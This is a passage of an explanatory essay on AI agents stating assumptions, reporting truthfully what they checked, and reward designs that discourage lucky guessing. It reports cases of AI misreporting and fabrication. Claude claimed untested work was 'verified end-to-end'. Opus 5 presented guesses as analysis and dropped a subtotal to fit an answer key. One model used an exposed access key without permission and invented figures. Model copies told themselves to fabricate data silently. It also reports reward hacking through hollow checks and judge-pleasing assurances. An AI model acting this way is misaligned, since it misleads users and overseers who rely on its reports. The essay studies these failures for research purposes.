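OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. An earlier version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions as appropriate. This is close to REVOIR's rule, because an assumption that wouldn't change the action isn't worth a question.

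The October 2026 revision puts more weight on judgment because, OpenAI says, its models are taking more consequential actions. Newsroom America reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use past conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. For example, if the manager spent last week complaining about the carrier, the agent has a reason to count by delivery date. It should still mention that reason in its answer, because the manager may have moved on to another problem and can't correct an inference they don't know about.

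Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (Askell and Carlsmith) asks them to be genuinely helpful and "broadly ethical", which includes being honest. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (Mowshowitz) lists being calibrated, transparent and forthright among the honesty properties. A calibrated model that gave the shipping definition a probability of 0.5 wouldn't state "120 orders were late" as fact, and a forthright one would also mention the 180 without waiting for the manager to ask.

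Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but criticises many of its new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The late-orders question is harder than most such examples because a model could defend either asking what "late" means, out of respect for the manager's intent, or answering 120 and flagging the guess, out of respect for the manager's time.

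## Saying truthfully what was checked

Suppose the agent writes to the manager: "I checked your records. Your company counts an order as late if it ships after the required date, and 120 orders were late in 2023." All of this may be true, but the agent has different grounds for each part. It *observed* the 120, because a query returned that number. It *inferred* the company's definition from the 12% in the old report. It *assumed*, without any evidence, that the manager wants the company's usual definition.

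The manager can't see these differences in the text, and "I checked your records" seems to cover everything. An agent can run the right check and still mislead the reader by describing it too broadly, so the wording of a report matters as much as the check. The manager could read the agent's log, but people hand work to an agent largely to avoid that. Other agents may also build on the report without redoing any of the work.

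### Unverified claims in everyday work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, gives counts of such misstatements in real work. Anthropic sampled 886 day-to-day internal uses of a nearly final version. Claude then searched the transcripts using two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic grouped the problems and published the size of each group with an example.

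Claude stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of the 886 uses, reported work as done or verified when it wasn't in 16, and invented details in 3. Together, these cases make up at most 6.8% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because a false claim can be detected only if something else in the transcript contradicts it. The counts are also only a rough guide to how often this happens, because Anthropic used a Claude model to search for examples of the model falling short of human researchers.

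In one of the 41 cases, Claude was monitoring a change that an engineer had just released to Anthropic's production systems. After about six minutes of data, it reported that the release looked healthy and that errors had not changed at all. An hour later, it still saw no reason to reverse the change. But it had searched the logs for only one error name, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under different names.

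Claude estimated that the problem had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the actual number was about a million. It had missed requests that hung until somebody abandoned them or they reached a one-hour limit, because these never produced a normal log entry. Claude also blamed the release for an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. Another agent had supplied that claim, and comparing two timestamps would have disproved it. Three times during the review, the user suspected a mistake and was right.

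Claude's early report correctly gave a count of zero for the one error it had searched for, but Claude was wrong to conclude "no errors" from that count. An accurate report would have been just as short: "No cases of this error in the first six minutes. I haven't searched for others." The engineer could then have asked for the missing search straight away.

In one of the 16 cases, Claude had rebuilt a workflow that produces a revenue report. It checked the code without running it, checked how the steps connected, simulated the permissions and confirmed that the data types matched. It should also have run the workflow, but instead it told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow at once and got an error. Unlike the coding agents whose tests passed but missed the mistake, Claude claimed a test it had never run. The user lost little time, but if the workflow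 had run only at the end of each month, the error might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

### How coding agents misreport their work

Users outside Anthropic see similar claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They call a claim *unfaithful* if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support.

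They began with 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, and compared each claim with the commands and outputs that came before it. They classified 339 claims and left out 56 more because they couldn't tell from the records what had happened.

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Claims | Subtypes |
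|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Part of the work was missing (110); the result failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle (71); a partial step or check served as proof that the whole thing worked (56) |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong check result (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong number (11) |
| Faulty explanation | 42 (12.4%) | Unproven cause (25); wrong technical rule (17) |
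| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

Some claims belong to more than one kind. Overstated success may lead the list partly because users easily notice it when they try the program and it fails. A result from the wrong version of a program is harder to spot, and users can't challenge the agent about an error they haven't noticed.

Most of these reports described real work. One agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, but filtered out everything except the line that gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean," although that line didn't show whether the tool had found any faults, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the previous version was still running and was the one the health check had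 tested.

An unfaithful claim takes a while to sort out even after the user has noticed it. On average, the user sent 4.3 further messages, and the agent spent 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes.

To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 work reports that didn't depend on complaints. One researcher compared the reports with the agents' records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 6.8% from Anthropic's review, which looked for mistakes that would embarrass a competent employee, because Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the records.

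They also built an automatic detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the log of the work that preceded it, but none of the later conversation. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each one with the log and gives a verdict with evidence. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and a single request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

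| Method | Unfaithful claims it caught | Alarms that were right | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Single request | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims, each of which combines missed cases and false alarms. The published rates imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful. A detector that misses 13% of the unfaithful claims is good enough to point a reviewer to doubtful claims, but not to replace the reviewer. The human labels are also imperfect and may share some of the detector's errors.

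The detector needs only the log because it checks whether the agent described its work correctly. For the late-orders answer, the detector could use the log to confirm that the query used shipping dates, but not to determine which date the manager meant.

### Confident answers that the model was unsure of

In the cases so far, the agent may have lost track of what it had checked. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes answers that the model presented as certain although its private reasoning showed it was guessing. Anthropic had another Claude model summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training and found a "surprising number" of such answers.

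One case was a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, Opus 5 wrote that it had no clear picture of the pattern and chose B because B was the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent along the shared edges. The user would have read this as the result of an analysis that the model had not done. Most of these cases involved mathematics. More rarely, the model gave a slightly different answer from the one it had reached, such as 0.82 after settling on 0.85 several times, with no reason for the change.

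Anthropic also monitored Opus 5's use inside the company, including some evaluations. On one multiple-choice accounting question, the model calculated 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It guessed which option the answer key would contain, chose an answer of about 3,600, and left out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic saw misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

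Milder overconfidence was apparently more common. People inside and outside the company who tried the model before its release complained that it made unsupported claims, sometimes based on invented data. The model often retracted these claims later. Yet in Anthropic's targeted tests, Opus 5 flagged the planted flaws in every data-analysis task and got a nearly perfect score for reading the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. On factual questions without web access, it gave more right answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and also more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often.

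I give the users' complaints more weight than the targeted tests, because the tests cover a few situations where the need for care is fairly obvious. Mythos 5 also reviewed a draft of the assessment and wrote that it understated Anthropic's own measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later retracted. Anthropic revised the text and plans new measures of overconfidence. Opus 5 dates from July 2026 and Anthropic has released newer models since, so the problem may now be larger or smaller.

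When an early version of Opus 5 invented facts, it may sometimes have had the information it needed to be honest. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and in some transcripts with invented facts, its descriptions called the content a fabrication. The descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic applied the tool mainly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. But if the descriptions are right, those inventions weren't honest mistakes.

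### Invented figures under a real source's name

Readers trust a number more when it has a source next to it, so a false source does extra harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had seen in its models over the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes the incidents as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

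Ball (2026), in *This Week in AI Docs*, a newsletter on technical documentation, summarises one case. A user asked a model a routine question about earnings in a California county and specified the source to use. The model found an exposed access key and used it without permission, but still couldn't retrieve the figures. It then made them up and presented them as data from that source. If it had written "I couldn't get the figures from that source", the user would have known to look elsewhere.

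In another case that Ball describes, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol instructed themselves to report falsely. When an agent's working memory fills up, it writes a summary and continues the task from that. In these summaries, the copies told themselves to fill gaps in historical data with made-up values, to say nothing about it, and to cover up places where versions of a source disagreed. OpenAI cautions that its reports describe single instances and don't show how often such things happen.

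### Tying each claim to its evidence

Yang and colleagues suggest that when an agent claims success, it should name the exact thing or version it means, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and whatever remains unchecked. With the labels "observed", "inferred" and "assumed" added, the agent's report on late orders might contain this table:

| Statement | Label | Evidence |
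|---|---|---|
| 120 of the 1,000 orders shipped after the required date | Observed | Result of query 3 |
| The old report counted late orders by shipping date | Inferred | 120 of 1,000 is 12%, the figure in the report |
| You want the same definition as the old report | Assumed | None |
| The 120 orders include no cancelled orders | Assumed | None; I didn't check |

The labels need strict rules to be useful. A statement counts as observed only if a tool's output contains that fact. It counts as inferred if the agent can name the observations it used and explain how they lead to the statement. Everything else is assumed. A conclusion can't have a stronger label than the weakest statement it depends on. "120 orders were late, in the sense you meant" is therefore an assumption, even though the number comes straight from a query.

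Invented probabilities show why that last rule matters. Let the count be right with probability 0.99, the inference about the old report with probability 0.95, and the assumption about the manager with probability 0.8. If these are independent and the answer needs all of them, it is right with probability

$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.8 \approx 0.75.$$

Running the query again could raise this by less than 0.01. Asking the manager which definition to use could raise it to 0.94 or more, and the manager can see from the label "assumed" where a reply would help.

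An agent that writes "verified end-to-end" about a workflow it never ran could just as easily write "observed". The software that runs the agent should therefore attach the query and its output from the log, and reject the label if the log has no matching entry. This would have caught the invented earnings figures, which no tool had returned, and the false claim about the revenue workflow, since the log contained no run of it.

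Claude's claim that the release was healthy would have passed, since the log did contain a search with a result of zero. The fault was that the claim covered all errors when the search covered only one. Catching that requires comparing the scope of the claim with the scope of the check, which FaithDetector attempts. Printing the search next to the claim would also help, because an engineer who reads "no errors" beside a search for a single error name can see that the search was too narrow.

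The scheme works least well for answers that come from reasoning alone, such as the cube puzzle. There is no tool output to check them against, and a model that invents an analysis can still label its answer "inferred". The model's private reasoning might reveal the invention, but users often can't see that reasoning.

An agent that passes on another agent's claim should include the original record, with its timestamp, or mark the claim as unchecked. Claude did neither when it repeated the other agent's claim about the early alert, although it had observed only that the other agent had made the claim. The same rule applies to notes that an agent writes for its own later steps. Yang and colleagues recommend that such notes list results with their evidence and list unfinished checks separately.

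### What the labels cost the reader

Labels make a report longer, and most readers want the answer first. Suppose labels add 20 seconds of reading, and each of the 4.3 extra messages in a typical dispute takes the user a minute. The labels then save the user time if they prevent one dispute in every 13 reports. This looks achievable because 37% of reports contain unfaithful claims, though many of those claims are minor or never lead to a dispute. But this calculation ignores the harm from false claims that nobody notices.

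The evidence is also useful only to someone who can read it. A manager who doesn't know SQL gains little from seeing the query and needs a description in words, such as "orders whose shipping date is after the required date". The agent writes that description and can get it wrong too. If the report includes both the query and the description, a colleague who knows SQL can compare them.

Too many labels can make the important ones hard to notice. An agent that marks every statement as assumed will never make a false claim, but it fails to convey what it has learned. One agent in SWE-chat reported that it had added a small help text in seven places, but one of them, a button, still lacked it. A good correction would keep the claim for the finished places and name the button as the exception. Withdrawing the whole claim would be safe but much less useful. FaithDetector sometimes required too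 much evidence. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it.

It therefore makes sense to label only the claims the reader will act on and link to the remaining evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that no one has yet tested how such reports affect readers' decisions. For a question as small as the late orders, the labels fit into ordinary sentences: "120 orders shipped after the required date (query attached). I inferred from the 12% in the old report that your company calls these late, and I assumed you mean the same." That takes a few seconds longer to read than "120 orders were late", but the manager can see which part to correct.

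## Training the habit

Telling an agent to check before it answers helps only to a limited extent. The strict prompt in AgentAbstain, for example, made Claude Opus 4.7 stop more often but hardly improved its ability to tell when it should stop. A developer can also train the habit with reinforcement learning, but the result depends on what the reward measures.

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a *process reward* scores the individual steps leading to it. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the leading search agents mostly learn from an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

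### Why a lucky guess earns full marks

Suppose a developer trains an agent on many versions of the late-orders question. The user means shipped late (A) in half of them, delivered late (B) in 30%, and late according to the status field (C) in 20%. An agent that always guesses A is right half the time. With the match rates assumed earlier, an agent that opens the old report is right 90% of the time, so an outcome reward favours checking on average.

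Training on a single task can discourage checking. A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, then strengthens whatever the better-scoring attempts did. When the user means A, every attempt that guesses A earns 1, while the report misleads one in ten of the attempts that open it. Training on that task therefore strengthens guessing, and training on other tasks has to undo this. If users meant A in 95% of the tasks, opening the report couldn't raise the score, because A would remain the best answer whatever the report showed.

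An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to check its guesses when the obvious guess is often wrong. In Ding and colleagues' file-format task, it produced a model that always tested first. But an outcome reward gives no credit for admitting that an answer is a guess, and a clarifying question earns no reward unless the training includes someone who can reply.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that benchmarks often reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way, and developers want their models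 to do well on them.

Searching for evidence doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a search tool raised their accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% but lowered their accuracy in declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. This drop was worst for questions that left out necessary context.

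Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and didn't train a model to test their argument. Their definition of an error also excludes ambiguous requests, as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The argument still applies to these requests, because right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking which kind of phone the user meant.

### When mistakes cost points

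Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than the threshold $t$, so answering is worthwhile only then. The rule is the same as the one for sending refunds, with the loss from a mistake, $L$, set to $t/(1-t)$.

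At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If an agent guesses A with a 0.5 probability of being right, its expected score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should say "I don't know". If it opens the old report first, its probability of being right rises to at least 0.82 whatever figure it finds, and its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Opening the report is therefore worth 0.6 points under this scoring, compared with 0.4 when mistakes carry no penalty.

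Stating the threshold lets a single model do well at every threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model would do better on some tests and a bold one on others. The scheme is still crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't allow for an answer such as "120 by shipping date, 180 by delivery date", which is more useful than either a bare number or "I don't know".

Rewarding models for declining doesn't guarantee that they decline the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the right answer among the options. When the right answer was an option, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The models differed far more in how readily they declined in general than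 in how they responded to a missing answer.

### Scoring each step against the evidence

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a process reward for the decision to stop or continue. The method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), trains agents in a simulator that creates each task and can determine what every action would reveal.

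In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent can lift one cup at a time or end the game by naming a cup. So far it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3.

The simulator first computes the *exact posterior*, the probabilities that follow from what the agent has seen:

$$P(i\mid\text{seen})=\frac{P(i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_j P(j)\,\ell_j}.$$

Here $P(i)$ is the prior probability that the cylinder is under cup $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the agent's observations fit that position and 0 otherwise. Each cup starts at 1/4. The observations rule out cups 1 and 3, so their probabilities drop to zero, which leaves cups 2 and 4 at 1/2 each. The simulator stores the cylinder's true position, cup 4, but this calculation doesn't use it.

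Next, a set of formulas called the *teacher policy* assigns a probability to each possible move. The value of an answer depends on the logarithm of its chance of being right and on how accurate the agent's answers have been, and it is discounted for time. To value a lift, the formulas find the value of the best move after each thing the agent might see, then average those values.

Naming cup 4 now has at most a 1/2 chance of being right, so its value is about ln 0.5 = −0.69. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 would show where the cylinder is, and the agent could then answer correctly one step later. If each step costs 2% of the final reward (an invented figure), the value of lifting is ln 0.98 = −0.02. The teacher answers with probability

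$$p_{\text{answer}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the value of the best answer minus the value of the best lift, here −0.67, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers the better move. With $\tau = 0.1$, the teacher answers about 0.12% of the time, split evenly between the two cups.

The reward for a move is the natural logarithm of the probability the teacher assigns to that move. The logarithm of 0.0006 is about −7.4, close to the published reward for naming cup 4. The table compares this reward with the outcome reward and with a reward from a judge that has access to the cylinder's location and scores the agent's stated belief.

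| Cups the agent says are possible | Move | RLVB reward | Judge's score | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/2 | Decided later |
| All | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/4 | Decided later |
| 2 and 4 | Name cup 4 | −7.42 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| 4 | Name cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

With RLVB, an agent that names cup 4 gets the same low reward whether or not the cylinder is there. Under the other two schemes, an agent that claims to know the cylinder is under cup 4 gets full marks if it guesses right. The judge gives that agent a higher score than one that correctly says two cups remain.

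During training, the agent tries several moves from the same position, and the method strengthens those that score above the average of the others. It therefore compares lifting and answering on the same evidence. GRPO instead credits every step in a game with the final result, so it treats the same two lifts as good or bad depending on whether the final guess was lucky.

### What the agents learned

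Sin and colleagues trained three small open models that read images as well as text, and tested them on three benchmarks. HiddenGames consists of seven games, including Minesweeper and the cups task, and the models had trained on other rounds of the same games. They had not trained on the other two benchmarks. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small window that it can move up to 35 times before answering. RoboQuest has household tasks in simulated kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one out.

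Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. GRPO with an outcome reward lowered it by 1.0 point. These are the averages over the three models:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with outcome reward | Accuracy with RLVB | Answered with sufficient evidence before training | Answered with sufficient evidence with RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
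| HiddenGames | 24.7% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 8% | 51% |
| Pro-Worlds | 17.4% | 15.1% | 30.2% | 0.4% | 12% |
| RoboQuest | 34.7% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 36% | 74% |

Evidence counts as sufficient when the exact posterior probability of the most likely answer is at least 0.95. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so evidence there counts as sufficient when the agent has met all of the task's evidence requirements. The last two columns exclude two HiddenGames tasks and two RoboQuest tasks because those tasks don't fit these measures.

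The outcome reward did badly partly because it often didn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. When every attempt at a task fails, they all score 0. After 50 rounds of training, this happened in 19% to 53% of the groups of attempts, depending on the model.

The gain from RLVB came almost entirely from collecting more evidence before answering. Sin and colleagues split the gain into the effect of having more evidence and the effect of answering better with the same evidence. These were +26.7 and −8.5 points on HiddenGames, +15.8 and −2.8 on Pro-Worlds, and +31.8 and +0.3 on RoboQuest. The agents chose informative steps about as often as before and didn't get better at interpreting what they saw.

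Training changed how the agents acted on their own uncertainty. Before each move, they listed the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still had several entries, untrained models gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%. Similarly, Su and Cardie found models that can identify an ambiguous question when asked but rarely mention the ambiguity in an answer.

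RLVB doesn't score the written list. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for writing an accurate list, its accuracy stayed the same on HiddenGames and fell on the other two benchmarks. At least in this test, rewarding the model for describing its uncertainty correctly didn't teach it to wait.

The trained agents also failed more often in two ways. They gave wrong answers despite having sufficient evidence in 10–15% of games, up from 2–4%, mainly because they gathered sufficient evidence more often and then misread it. The share of HiddenGames rounds that ended without an answer rose from 7% to 19%. Nearly all of these were in Minesweeper, where agents kept making moves that revealed nothing new.

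The larger limitation is that RLVB needs a simulator that can list the possible answers and calculate how likely each observation is under each of them. For the late-orders question, this would require a list of possible readings of the question, their priors and the chance that an old report matches the user's meaning. The 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 in this example are invented, and a real company folder doesn't contain the true values.

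### Rewarding accurate confidence

A calibration reward doesn't need a simulator. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing its likeliest answer and stating its confidence honestly.

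In the late-orders example, guessing A has an expected reward of 0.25 at 50% confidence and 0 at 100% confidence. Opening the old report and then stating the correct posterior raises the expected reward to 0.81, so this reward favours both checking and admitting any remaining doubt.

With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, a model could score higher with an answer certain to be wrong than with its best answer. The wrong answer, given with zero confidence, would receive 0. A best answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

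Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which each require two paragraphs of evidence, after removing one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. Compared with training for correctness alone, their method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34.

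On six other kinds of questions, the gap was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The experiments also supplied all the evidence in advance, so they don't show whether a calibration reward would lead an agent to look for more.

### Charging for searches

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, reward right answers but reduce the reward when the model searches more than necessary. In one version, the reward for a right answer is

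$$\lambda^{m-n},$$

where $m$ is the number of searches in this attempt, $n$ is the smallest number in any successful attempt at the same question, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each unnecessary search halves the reward. A stricter version gives nothing to an attempt that searched if another attempt got the right answer without searching.

With the strict penalty, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 36% of the questions in a general-knowledge set from memory. It used 0.64 searches per question and reached 56.4% accuracy, while a model that could search freely used one search per question and reached 57.3%. On HotpotQA, searches fell from 3.0 to 1.1 and accuracy from 56.3% to 53.3%.

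The trained model's attempts to search could also be used to decline questions. Gul and colleagues removed the search tool and counted any attempt to search as "I don't know". On the general-knowledge set, the model then declined 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and about 19% of those the original model always got right.

The training was fragile. The strict penalty made the model stop searching altogether on two of the three question sets unless an earlier stage had shown it examples with different numbers of searches. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with a helper that always gave the right answer, every model learned to ask every time. Training with a simulated user who always answers clarifying questions perfectly could have the same effect.

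The penalty also has a problem with ambiguous requests. In half the late-orders tasks, the intended meaning would be the shipping date, so an unsupported guess at it would be right. Under the strict version, every attempt that opened the old report on those tasks would then receive no reward. Obscure facts pose less of a problem because a model is unlikely to guess them by luck.

### Charging for questions and words

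Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train a model to choose between answering, asking a question and giving answers for several readings. The reward is

$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\times\text{questions}-\beta\times\text{words},$$

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model sees the prices $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in its prompt and has to adapt to them.

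Suppose the three readings of "late" are equally likely and the penalty for asking a question is 20 points. Before any penalty for length, guessing scores about 33 points on average, asking and then giving a one-word answer scores 80, and a 12-word answer that covers all three readings scores 100. If each word loses 0.1 points, the 12-word answer is best, at 98.8. If each word loses 5 points, the 12-word answer drops to 40 and asking is best, at 75.

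The method also deals with lucky guesses by averaging the reward for each action over all the readings of a question and training only on the action with the highest average. A guess of 120 therefore counts as right for one reading and wrong for the other two, whichever reading the simulated user meant.

Berant and colleagues tested this on questions about financial documents and tables. On the ambiguous questions, their trained Gemma 2 9B averaged 54.3 points. The untrained model averaged 42.4 when it always answered at once and 45.5 when it always asked a question. The trained model asked a question in 43% of conversations about ambiguous questions and 21% of those about clear ones.

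Prompting alone didn't get larger models to do this. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the price of asking rose, from 24% of the time when asking was free to 50% at the highest price. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may respond better to stated prices.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to set the point penalties, and users will rarely say how many points to deduct for a question. Training also requires a list of interpretations and answers for every question. Even with these, the model scored 11 points below what the best choices in hindsight would have earned on the ambiguous financial questions. Unlike RLVB, the method treats the document as given, so it doesn't teach the model when to look for more data.

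### Checks made for show

A developer could simply pay the agent a bonus for each check, but the agent could then earn the bonus with a check that tells it nothing. In the late-orders example, this query would count:

```sql
SELECT 1;
```

The empty query always returns 1, whatever "late" means. Searching the saved queries takes more work and earns the same bonus. If the training tasks nearly always expect the shipping date, searching doesn't improve the answer either, so training would favour the empty query.

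Something similar happened with GPT-5.1. In a passage that the forum commenter Jayjader quotes, OpenAI describes a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This "calculator hacking" made up most of the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI found in the released model. OpenAI has since added a test for this behaviour and used it on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

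A related problem is that a model rewarded by a judge can learn to raise its scores without improving its answers. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what a tool would return, began adding assurances of success to its predictions or repeating the judge's criteria. Its scores rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. In an earlier case, an assistant trained with a method called SALMON began ending its answers with claims that they were helpful or perfect. Its developers stopped this by adding a rule against judging its own performance.

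Some judges are harder to persuade. Yang and colleagues also mention a test in which fixed persuasive messages with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. The danger is greater when the message accompanies real work and the judge cannot easily verify it.

One remedy is to base the reward on what the check could show. A simulator can compute a query's results under each reading and give no bonus if they are all the same. `SELECT 1` would then earn nothing, and searching the saved queries would earn something even if it found no match. A judge can also score the log of the work without seeing the agent's description of it.

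RLVB avoids rewarding assurances because its reward doesn't depend on anything the agent writes about its beliefs. It is less effective against useless steps, because a step that reveals nothing adds only a small delay, while answering too early loses several points. On the cups task, one trained model often lifted the cup it had already decided on before naming it. Such a lift could expose a mistake, but when the model had been wrong, its next note repeated the same wrong answer 66% of the time across the cups task and a similar one with lamps.

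### From puzzles to office work

RLVB's gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks, with accuracy rising by an average of 12.8 points on Pro-Worlds and 24.6 on RoboQuest. But those tasks still have clear goals and a single right answer that the agent can find by looking. The gains also depended on how much a step revealed. RLVB brought no improvement in Minesweeper or a maze game, even though the models had trained on both. In those games, a typical step raised the probability of the right answer by about a point or less.

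The effect of Gul and colleagues' search penalty carried over to another set of factual questions. After training on HotpotQA, their model declined 78% of the new questions that the original model always got wrong and about 26% of those it always got right. When they trained it only on questions that need two searches, it did poorly on questions that need one, so it had apparently learned something about the format of its training questions as well as the limits of its knowledge.

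*ABSeeker* (2026) is closer to ordinary work because its agents search the web. The training judges each step by working backwards from the known answer, so it can reward a useful search in a failed attempt and penalise a wasted one in a successful attempt. A four-billion-parameter model scored 55.3% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and beat the other agents of its size on all five benchmarks. The method needs the right answer, though not a list of every possible one. A question about late orders has no right answer until somebody knows what the user meant.

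Aggarwal's small model also provides some evidence. It was trained on invented cases about dice and jars, and then declined to make unfounded predictions about markets. Those subjects are very different, but the model only had to decide whether the data it was given were enough to answer the question. It didn't have to find the data or work out what a user meant. None of these studies tested whether a trained agent checks an ambiguous word in a real company's files.

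A developer could narrow the gap by simulating the office. A program could generate thousands of fictional companies, give each one a definition of "late", and generate old reports and saved queries that follow it with varying reliability. It could also simulate users who sometimes want a different definition. Because the developer would know how the program made each folder, the program could compute the exact posterior and use it to reward the agent, as in the cups task.

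The agent would then learn how reliable reports are in the simulation, and it would stop too early in a real company with less reliable reports. Varying the reliability between simulated companies would help if each folder contained clues to it, such as whether the report came from the user's own department.

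## Measuring the habit

A developer who has trained an agent to check its guesses still needs to test whether it does. The share of correct final answers is the easiest thing to measure, but, like an outcome reward, it counts a lucky guess the same as a checked answer. Suppose an agent answers 70% of a set of questions about late orders correctly. If the usual guess, that "late" means "shipped late", is right for half of the questions, and opening the old report leads to the right reading 90% of the time, the agent must have opened the report in about half of its runs. If the usual guess is right for 70% of the questions, an agent that never opens the report gets the same score.

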